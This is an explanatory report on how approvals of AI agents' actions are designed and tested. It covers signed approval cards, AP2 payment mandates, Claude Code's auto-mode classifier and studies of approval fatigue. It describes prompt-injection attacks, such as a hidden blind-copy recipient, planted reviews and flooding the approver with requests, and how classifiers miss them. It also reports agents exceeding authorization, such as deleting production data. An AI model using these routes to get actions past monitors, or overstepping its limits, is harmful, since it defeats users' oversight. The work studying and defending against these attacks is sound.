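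4. A fixed policy allows the call, refuses it or demands an approval. In the last case, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The user opens the gateway's approval page on her phone. Code on the gateway draws the approval card from the stored call.
6. If she approves, her phone signs a challenge that contains the hash in a scrambled form.
7. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

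In symbols, if *D* is the canonical description of the call, the gateway computes

*h* = SHA-256(*D*) and *c* = SHA-256(*label*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, *label* identifies the type of approval, *id* is the reference number, *n* is a random value used only once, and *g* is the hash of any standing permission the user grants at the same time. The phone signs *c*. If the agent later submits different details, they produce a different *h*, and the gateway runs nothing.

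The gateway runs its own stored copy, so the agent cannot swap the call after the user approves it. The extra computation takes a few milliseconds, far less time than the user needs to read the card.

The card's title lists every recipient, account, web address and file location in the call. The gateway makes invisible characters visible and shortens very long values so the agent can't push the important part off the screen. If the card includes the agent's explanation, it appears in a collapsed box with a warning that it may be false.

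Users can also tick "allow similar", but this grants much less than the usual "always allow" button. It can let only the amount vary, up to a limit, and free text, up to a maximum length, while the recipient stays fixed. The permission covers one tool in one session, allows a fixed number of uses, and expires.

Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that a good approval should have:

1. The agent cannot read, forge or reuse the approval, answer for the user, or alter what she sees.
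2. The action that runs is the one she approved, in every detail.
3. Each approval expires and works only once.
4. Trusted code draws the card from the action, and two different actions never produce the same card.
5. An outsider who has the user's public key can check what her device signed.
6. A standing permission covers only actions within the limits she signed.
7. The agent cannot get its way by sending a flood of requests.

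The researchers verified a model of the design with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols for any number of sessions. Effect binding holds in the model under three assumptions: the user decides based on the card and not the agent's explanation, only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and the approval page shows the card that matches the challenge. When they dropped any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. Careful programming can support the assumptions about registration and the page, but a proof can't show whether people read the card.

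### An email with a hidden recipient

Suppose the user asks her agent to email a report to her boss. An attacker who controls the agent has it send the report as requested, with a blind copy to his own address. The agent's description of the email is accurate except that it leaves out the copy.

If the agent writes the approval card, the user sees the right file, the right subject and her boss's address. If the gateway builds the card from the call, the title shows her boss's address and a second one, with a warning below it that there are two recipients. Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to 15 language models from nine companies, acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved the agent's card and refused the gateway's.

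The models responded reasonably the first time. An honest agent sending a legitimate email would have written the same description, so the two cases were indistinguishable in the sense of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof. Adding the missing line of text helped, whereas using a better model would not have.

A complete card can still mislead the user if the harm lies outside the call. For the auditor's report in Hossain and colleagues' example, the gateway's card would show the correct recipient and an ordinary file name. It wouldn't show where the file's contents came from, because ASU doesn't track that.

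The design also relies on calls that include meaningful details, such as a payee and an amount. An agent that works through a browser may ask only to click a certain button, as Claude's extension did with the product reviews, and binding the approval to that exact click wouldn't make the request any clearer. Kodathala and colleagues point to another proposal, the Verifiable Action Card, which reconstructs the action in the browser and shows the card in the browser's own frame, where a web page can't draw. It doesn't use a second device or a signature.

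### What the experiments found

The approvers in these experiments were language models or simple programs whose error rates the researchers assumed, not people. The results therefore show how much each design reveals to an approver, but not how often a person would notice what it reveals.

Effect binding gave the clearest result. Kodathala and colleagues tested four attacks that happen after approval: changing the action's details, reusing an old approval, using a standing permission for a new recipient, and switching the file that a location points to. All four succeeded every time when the approval was tied only to a session or run, and none succeeded against ASU. The design makes this result expected, but it is still a real gain and adds a few milliseconds of computing.

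They then replayed 609 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo, a public test set. In each, the agent asked for approval of the attacker's action but described the one the user wanted. One of two simulated approvers compared everything on the screen with the task, more thoroughly than any person would. The other accepted the agent's description whenever it was shown.

| What the approver saw | Attacks that succeeded, thorough approver | Attacks that succeeded, trusting approver |
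|---|---|---|
| The agent's own description | 54% | 54% |
| A request for a one-time code | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Full card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Full card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The fall from 54 to 3 percent is the paper's main result on forged descriptions. The remaining 3 percent are actions the policy allowed without confirmation, such as fetching a web page. But the full card did not help the trusting approver while it still included the agent's explanation. Developers would do better to leave the explanation off unless users need it to understand the request.

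The approach in the third row is close to what the payment rules require. It works fairly well, but payee and amount don't cover an email's subject, text or an extra recipient. In another test, where the agent described its actions honestly and the approver sometimes overlooked small differences, attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time when the card showed only payee and amount, and 6 percent of the time with the full card.

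The 15 language models also judged a larger set of 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious, four times each. With only the agent's description, they caught 30 percent of the harmful requests. With the card drawn from the call, they caught 98 percent, and the weakest model caught 90 percent. Removing the agent's explanation from the card barely changed the models' results.

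The 30 percent average depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. The models caught none of the hidden recipients from the description, because it gave no sign of them. They caught 96 percent of the attacks that used a look-alike web address, because the description repeated the address. The size of the improvement is therefore less informative than the fact that every model improved.

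The better card also led the models to refuse 16 percent of the harmless requests, whereas they had refused none based on the description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 objected to placeholder text that the researchers had put where the real report or message would be. Without those, the rate would be about 2 percent. A developer who shows users more detail should still expect some extra refusals, as happened in Hossain and colleagues' study with volunteers.

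Approving actions on a phone had no measurable advantage over using a trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no signature. The card did as well in 137 of 140 comparisons and in every AgentDojo test, and the three differences came from the "allow similar" option. But the researchers never let the attacker tamper with the computer's display, so these experiments couldn't have shown an advantage for a separate screen. A phone is probably worth the trouble if an attacker might take over the computer, or if the user may later have to prove what she approved.

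Flooding the user with requests remains a problem. When the agent could send up to 30 harmful requests in a session, at least one always got past a simulated human. ASU allows only one open card per session, limits the rate of requests and locks the agent out after three refusals. With such limits, the attack still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the settings.

A short calculation shows why. If an approver misses a harmful request with probability *m*, and the attacker gets *k* independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability

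1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

If an approver misses one harmful request in five, an attacker who makes 30 attempts has a 99.9 percent chance of getting at least one approved. With three attempts, the chance is still 49 percent. To bring the three-attempt figure below 5 percent, the approver would have to miss fewer than one harmful request in about 59. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Repeated questions may make the approver less careful, which would raise the attacker's chance further.

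Asking for confirmation less often can help, but only if the agent still asks the right questions. In a simulation that assumed users grow fatigued, attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the agent asked about everything and in 62 percent when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 percent, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a question. The ranking of these policies changes with the assumed fatigue, so it does not reliably show which is best.

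All the AgentDojo and model tests used attacks the researchers chose, against a card they designed. An attacker who studied ASU might find something they missed. The comparison between bound and unbound approvals should still hold, because it depends on what the gateway will run.

### Approval in existing agent software

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten software packages that developers use to build agents. They could measure effect binding, meaning whether the approved details stay fixed after approval, in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the details fixed, one did so partly, and four let other software change them. None of the seven they tested for flooding limited the number of requests within a run. The researchers judged that none of the packages produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

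The audit left out Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so it isn't evidence about the coding agents most people use. It found that the standard pause for approval often leaves out protections that developers then have to add themselves.

Some designs, such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, do much better. The toolkit ties each approval to a hash of the whole action, accepts each approval only once, and doesn't count a language model's answer as a human's. It leaves developers to set limits on flooding.

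At the other extreme, a form prompt in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, need not show the exact action being approved. The software passes on whatever text the tool's server supplies. In one test, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both went through after the user's side accepted. Under the protocol's specification, developers are already supposed to handle sensitive requests another way.

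### Signed purchases in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, much as Kodathala and colleagues do.

When the user is present, the merchant first signs a checkout listing the items and their prices. The agent then prepares a Checkout Mandate, which authorizes the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which authorizes the payment. Both contain a hash of the checkout. The agent passes them to a "trusted surface", which shows the user the checkout and obtains her signature. This surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model. Before completing the sale, the merchant checks that the hash matches, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the Payment Mandate.

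If planted text leads the agent to put the wrong item in the basket, the user can see it on the trusted surface and refuse to sign. The agent can't swap the item after she has signed, because the hash would no longer match. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which adapts the protocol to Google's compatible shopping standard, requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signature, so the user and the merchant have both signed the same basket.

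AP2 meets the effect-binding condition well when the user is there to approve. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, every attempt to change a protected detail in a mandate failed. The sample approval card was weaker because it showed a payee name that the merchant chooses, while the mandate identifies the payee by a separate code. Two different payees could therefore look the same to the user. Developers can fix this flaw in the example code, but it could end up in real products because developers do copy such code.

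Independence depends more on who runs the system. AP2 lets one company play several or all roles, so the same company may supply both the agent and the trusted surface. It also lets a merchant accept a mandate without a signature from the user's own key if the agent's provider is on a trusted list. The merchant then relies on the provider to have prevented its agent from using the approval button.

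AP2 also has an autonomous mode for when the user is away. The user signs an "open" mandate in advance, which limits what the agent may buy and how it may pay. The agent later signs the final purchase with its own key, and the merchant checks that the purchase fits the limits. By the two-part test, an approval does not protect this purchase, since the agent produces the final signature and the user never saw the basket. The limits protect her instead, but if she allowed any shop to sell her running shoes for up to $120, a planted review could still steer the agent to a worthless pair at $119.

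The limits need enforcement too. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't buy twice on one permission. But the agent itself has to follow this rule, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Kodathala and colleagues found that two payments, each within the budget, both passed unless the developer's software kept a running total.

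### Logins in 1Password for Claude

1Password applies a similar idea to logins. 1Password for Claude, which runs on Macs, lets Anthropic's assistant sign in to websites without seeing the user's passwords. Wang announced a predecessor for agents on the Browserbase platform in October 2025, in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*.

When Claude needs to sign in, it sends 1Password a request that names the site and may give a reason. The 1Password desktop app, which is separate from both Claude and the browser, then asks the user which logins to release. The app treats the request's contents as unverified and uses them only to find matching logins and to show the user what Claude wrote. If the user approves, the browser extension fills in the login on a matching website and submits the form, while Claude stops reading the page.

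This fixes much of what went wrong in the attacks on the Comet browser, where the unlocked extension signed the agent in without asking. While Claude controls a tab, the extension removes its own buttons and suggestions from the page, so the agent has nothing to click there. The user gives approval somewhere that an agent confined to the browser can't reach. 1Password acknowledges that software running under the user's own account could interfere, so the separation may be weaker if an agent can also run commands on the user's Mac.

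The approval covers certain logins for one session of Claude, but not what Claude does with the account. If the user approves a login to her bank so that Claude can download a statement, and planted text then steers Claude towards a transfer, 1Password can no longer intervene. The company states this limit and leaves the agent's behavior after the login to Anthropic's safeguards. The released login also stays available until the session ends, for up to nine hours, so the approval isn't single-use in the sense of the seven properties.

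A bank that demanded a separate approval for the transfer, with the amount and payee on the customer's phone, would supply the missing half.

### Standards bodies and payment regulators

On April 28, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced a working group on agents. It said that current authentication and authorization methods "were designed for direct human interaction", and that services lack a reliable way to verify who authorized an agent's action and within what limits. Google has given AP2 to the alliance as a starting point for a payment standard. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for signed records of what a user authorized.

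Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes these records as evidence for banks, card networks and merchants to check independently. The records should make disputes easier to settle, but in the autonomous mode they can show only that a purchase stayed within the user's limits, not that she wanted it. In September, the alliance's chief executive wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of who is really behind an agent's transaction remained unresolved.

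EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for purchases by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorized the agent to do, information they don't routinely share today.

In October, PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. In *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, Albu (2026) reports that the regulator worries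 most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms have to work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation, meaning a licence to do business rather than a customer's permission for one payment.

The EU is closer to a rule that would affect individual purchases. Its planned payment regulation would exempt some payments from strong customer authentication, a check with two independent factors, if the merchant initiates them without the payer's involvement, as with a subscription. A company selling shopping agents might hope to use the same exemption.

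In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) argues that a purchase made by a customer's agent doesn't qualify for the exception for merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). If a customer tells her agent to buy something, she triggers the payment herself. The exception also requires her to have given the merchant a mandate, while her instructions usually go to the agent. She could set up a standing mandate with a particular merchant, but doing so remotely would require strong authentication if her payment provider takes part. Labeling a payment as merchant-initiated in the card system doesn't help, because the label records only what the sender claims.

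This reading of the text comes from Berryman, a payments practitioner, not from a court. The Council of the EU adopted its position on October 29, 2026, but the regulation is not yet law. A May note from the Council, *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026), refers to an early second-reading agreement with the European Parliament, so the wording may not change much.

If he is right, a purchase made in AP2's autonomous mode would not normally qualify for this exception in Europe, because an open mandate normally gives authority to the agent. Unless another exception applied, a customer who had told her agent to buy a flight when the price fell would still have to approve the amount and the airline at the time of payment.

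## How often people catch a harmful request

An approval request that shows the airline and the amount protects a customer only if she refuses when either is wrong. The experiments on effect binding couldn't measure how often people refuse in such cases. Anthropic tested this on people in 2026, before making automatic review the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew the project as a coding study and worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also tested auto mode's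 classifier on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these counts.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
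| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the testers and auto mode allowed it, the number of dangerous commands stopped would rise from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught about 5 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116) and about 15 percent of those it blocked (137 of 937). If the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. Adding the testers helps so little because auto mode already blocked most of the commands they caught.

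Letting the user overrule the classifier would be much worse than using both. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job, but it may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If every blocked command had gone to a tester whose answer was final, only the 137 commands in the top left cell, 13 percent of the total, would have stayed blocked. That figure is probably too low, since a user who has just seen a block has a reason to look harder.

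The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. A likely reason is that people stop reading prompts that have always turned out to be harmless. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for instance by working faster, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor timed the swap randomly.

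These rates can replace the invented value of *d* in the rule that a question is worth the interruption when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. In the example of the $2,000 invoice, the reviewer noticed half of the wrong payments, so the expected saving was $1.00. If she notices 13.6 percent, the saving is 27 cents, barely more than the 25 cents that the interruption costs. At 5 percent, it is 10 cents. Someone who clicks without reading spends far less than 30 seconds, so the prompt may still save more than it costs, but $1.90 of the original $2.00 expected loss remains.

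### Reasons to discount the figures

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. It was justifying a product change, and it says in the same announcement that companies using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones. If there were only a few, the 110 that both reviewers missed could be one or two commands repeated many times.

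It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused during the study, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would catch every harmful one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, partly fills this gap by reporting that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work.

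The 13.6 percent may understate what developers would catch in their own work, because the testers were working on a stranger's code and had little to lose. A developer would probably read a command more carefully if it would delete her own database. The testers' experience is also unclear. The text of the announcement calls them professional testers, but a chart caption reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison calls them developers.

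Other features of the study should have made the task easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the swapped commands were plainly dangerous. An attacker who plants text would rather have the agent request something that looks routine, like the access request in Hossen's tests. Such requests should be harder for both people and classifiers to catch. The study therefore doesn't show how often either would catch an injected action.

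It doesn't give one for purchases or consent screens either. Many people can't read a shell command, but almost anyone can compare €80 with €800. A consent screen is somewhere in between, because its buttons are familiar but its permission names often aren't.

For coding commands, though, these objections can't explain the whole gap, because the testers would have had to catch 6.5 times as many commands to match auto mode.

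### People watching agents in other settings

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' approval study did much better, refusing 45 to 76 percent of the harmful requests depending on the screen. But their only task was to review requests, half of which were harmful, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a whole session and were busy with other work. Rarity and distraction probably explain a good part of the difference, but the requests also differed, so the two studies can't show how much each factor mattered.

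Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested something closer to an injection attack in everyday use. They had 303 people use an agent for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and arranged for an attack on the agent to succeed each time. In five of the nine scenarios, the attack was planted text, such as a hidden note in a CV that changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

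| Warning | Participants who noticed something, or were unsure |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Of the people shown only the notice, 2.7 percent could say what had gone wrong. Interruptions helped most when the answer was easy to check. In a web search task, the alert raised the share of people who noticed the problem from 9.8 to 50 percent, but in a travel booking task it rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent.

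The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. It also measures what people noticed rather than what they would have refused. The result for the alert is still striking, because the alert appeared only when the system had already identified the output as suspicious. At that point, the software could stop the agent instead of relying on the user to work out what is wrong.

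Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. Several said the warnings had made the system seem safer.

The best evidence on how people oversee an agent in a browser comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone on websites containing one dark pattern, and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight other tasks. The researchers showed recordings of the agent so that its behavior was the same for everyone. Participants could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent.

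Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the trap 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when overseeing Operator. The paper reports that oversight improved avoidance in 14 tasks, but its results show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the trap in both conditions, and in the remaining two, the overseers did worse.

The agent may account for much of this gain. When Operator worked alone in an earlier phase of the research, it avoided eleven of the traps and stopped to ask the user in the other five. On those five tasks, where a human decision should matter most, people avoided the trap 33 percent of the time when working alone and 54 percent when overseeing the agent. Each single-task figure comes from only about eleven people, so comparisons between individual traps are unreliable.

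Participants also saw less of each website when they oversaw the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight found it hard to follow the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time, and 13 had to guess why it made a choice.

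The websites were deceptive but didn't contain instructions for the agent, and Operator is now an old product. Overseers would probably narrow their attention in the same way during injection attacks, though. An overseer who follows only the agent's next step is unlikely to read even visible text that an attacker has planted elsewhere on the page.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93 percent it reported in March. It takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, which may well be true, but the approval rate can't prove it.

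Let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful prompts that the user catches, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that she refuses for some other reason, such as a clumsy command. She then approves

(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *d*)

of all prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and she refuses 3 percent of the harmless ones, her approval rate is 96.9 percent if she catches every harmful prompt and 97.0 percent if she catches none. When harmful requests are rare, a careful reviewer and a careless one have almost the same approval rate. The rise since March could likewise mean that people read less, or that newer models propose fewer bad commands. Telling these apart takes a test like the one with swapped commands.

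Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They are evidently willing to say no when the agent explains in ordinary language what it intends to do before it starts. But they may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the figure is evidence that they pay attention, not that they can spot danger. Plan approval also offers limited protection against text planted by an attacker, because the agent often reads that text only after the user has approved the plan.

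Many users have set Claude Code to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of its command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent allow programs that can run almost anything. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users have granted nearly unlimited permission. Sixty-two percent had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks switched off.

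This is good evidence that people find the prompts burdensome, whatever they do with the ones they still see.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully read most or all of the code an agent writes. So developers who read code carefully seem hardly more careful about actions, even though an action can leak a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of the others). The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may hear of more incidents, and the difference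 remained. The answers are self-reports, and the sample wasn't representative.

People's reviewing behavior also changes with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes in public projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share they approved rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human developers' changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would make fewer comments reasonable, and the study had no measure of code quality that could settle this.

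The problem is older than AI agents. NIST tightened its login rules partly because of fatigue from repeated push prompts. Hossain and colleagues cite studies from 2010 to 2013 showing that few people read phone apps' permission screens, that people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, and that the effect of browser warnings depended heavily on their design. An agent adds to the problem by producing dozens of requests during one job.

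*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model to suggest that asking users to confirm every risky action can be less safe than asking about only some of them. The fatigue simulation by Kodathala and colleagues suggests the same. Neither tested real people, so how often an agent should ask a real user remains unknown.

The alternatives to confirmation prompts also have drawbacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a standing permission widens what the agent may do, while a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach, protects only if someone has configured it correctly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. If so, a permission system that learns from a user's past approvals risks treating those approvals as the user's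 actual preferences.

### Damage in real use

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and auto mode. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged and whose users had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

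This comparison supports the controlled study, but it is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged many sessions in which the classifier had already stopped the dangerous step, that alone would make auto mode's share look lower.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) independently gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 products and described 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

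The paper lists user review among the causes in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, as in the "YOLO mode" of the paper's title, which runs everything without a prompt. In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the request, for example because it named a routine setup script but didn't show the harmful code inside. Six reports must belong to both groups. Review in this collection usually failed because the user was never asked, and less often because the prompt was uninformative, rather than because the user ignored a clear warning.

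Public reports can't show how often people catch harmful requests, because people seldom post about commands they refused. They do show that missing one can do permanent damage. Among reports with information on whether the user could recover the files, 40 percent described a permanent loss of some or all of them. Planted instructions were a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports, so most of this damage happened without an attacker.

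### What automated approvers miss

According to Anthropic's March description, the classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content of the files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and keeps most planted text away from it. Leaving out the explanations is sensible, since an agent's own description misled the language models that Kodathala and colleagues tested as approvers. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one stopped. The classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files within the project.

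In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorized, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's consent to the task as consent to that action. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

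Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August announcement compares auto mode with typical users, a lower standard, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, then spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. This is encouraging because the improvement can't have come from memorizing the attacks.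 Across all the attacks, shared and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns that 7 percent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but points out that it would have let through the remaining 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the study. An attacker can look for those commands, which an accident may never produce. If each attempt had an independent 11 percent chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30 percent of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since the classifier may well judge the same command the same way each time. But this also means that an attacker who finds a command that works can keep using it.

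Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. The Trajectory Labs test provides little evidence about the classifier, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Willison gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code. Each command would look like ordinary development work, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent the harm.

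Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each task with a harmless version that used the same request and command, so an approver that saw only the command couldn't tell them apart. With auto mode's approval system, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the approver what changed. It reduced that figure to 6.9 percent and blocked only 2 percent of the harmless versions.

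In these runs, neither the agent nor the model behind the classifier was Anthropic's, so 62.7 percent doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. The researchers were also testing their own system, on tasks designed to show its advantage. The comparison is still informative because both systems used the same agent and approver model, and the difference came from what information the approver received. A better model wouldn't help much if the harmful code were in a file it never received.

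An attacker could get past Caper with a tool that does nothing harmful until it leaves the isolated copy. Caper also suits files better than email or payments, since a message sent during a trial run can't be recalled. For those actions, the software has to hold back the real request and show the approver what it would have sent.

### Automatic review beyond coding

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. By November 12, according to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while runs without a user present still started in manual mode. A person who never changes the settings now sees far fewer prompts, and the classifier makes most of the decisions she used to make.

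On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps the following week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the published figures are only for Claude Code. The testers and the classifier were compared on coding commands, so the 89 percent catch rate may be higher or lower when an assistant connected to someone's mail and documents tries to send a message or share a folder.

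## Limits that do not depend on anyone noticing

The classifier in auto mode, like the people it replaced, judges whether a proposed action is harmful and is sometimes wrong. Other limits don't require this judgment. A program compares the agent's request with something the user decided earlier and refuses it if the two don't match, however convincing the planted text was and whether or not anyone is at the screen.

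### The authority envelope gate

When the agents in Hossen's tests approved access that no user had asked for, the service had nothing to compare the approval with. Hossen's "authority envelope gate" compares it with an authority envelope, the set of exact grants that the user's task names. The service receives this envelope before the agent starts. For access to an account, a grant consists of the application, the account and the scope (the permissions the application would get). For a webhook, the grant is the address that will receive the events.

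If *E* is the envelope and *r* is the grant in a request, the service completes the request only if

*r* ∈ *E*.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. She names no grant, so the envelope *E* is empty. Planted text on the page leads the agent to a consent screen, where it approves access for an application called Billing Export Helper. The service refuses the grant because it is not in *E*. Nothing on the page could have changed this, because the service had the envelope before the agent opened the page.

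Now suppose she asks the agent to approve Billing Export Helper's access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive. The envelope contains only that grant. The service allows a consent-page request for the archive account but refuses one for Billing Workspace, because the account doesn't match. An envelope that named only the application would have allowed both requests.

In all 70 attack runs with the gate, the agent still sent the request, often more than once, and the service rejected all 103 requests. The action went through in all 73 control runs where the task named it.

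The design ensured that no attack could succeed, since the attack tasks had empty envelopes and the test site offered no other route to the action. The runs are more useful as evidence that the gate works without making the agent any harder to fool. The 73 successes were also easier to achieve than they would be in practice. In some runs the test setup gave the service the envelope directly, and in the others a simple program extracted it from tasks written in one of two fixed forms. Ordinary requests would need a more capable program, probably a language model, and if it got the envelope wrong, the gate would allow or block the wrong actions. That model could be given only the user's words, which would keep planted text from reaching it.

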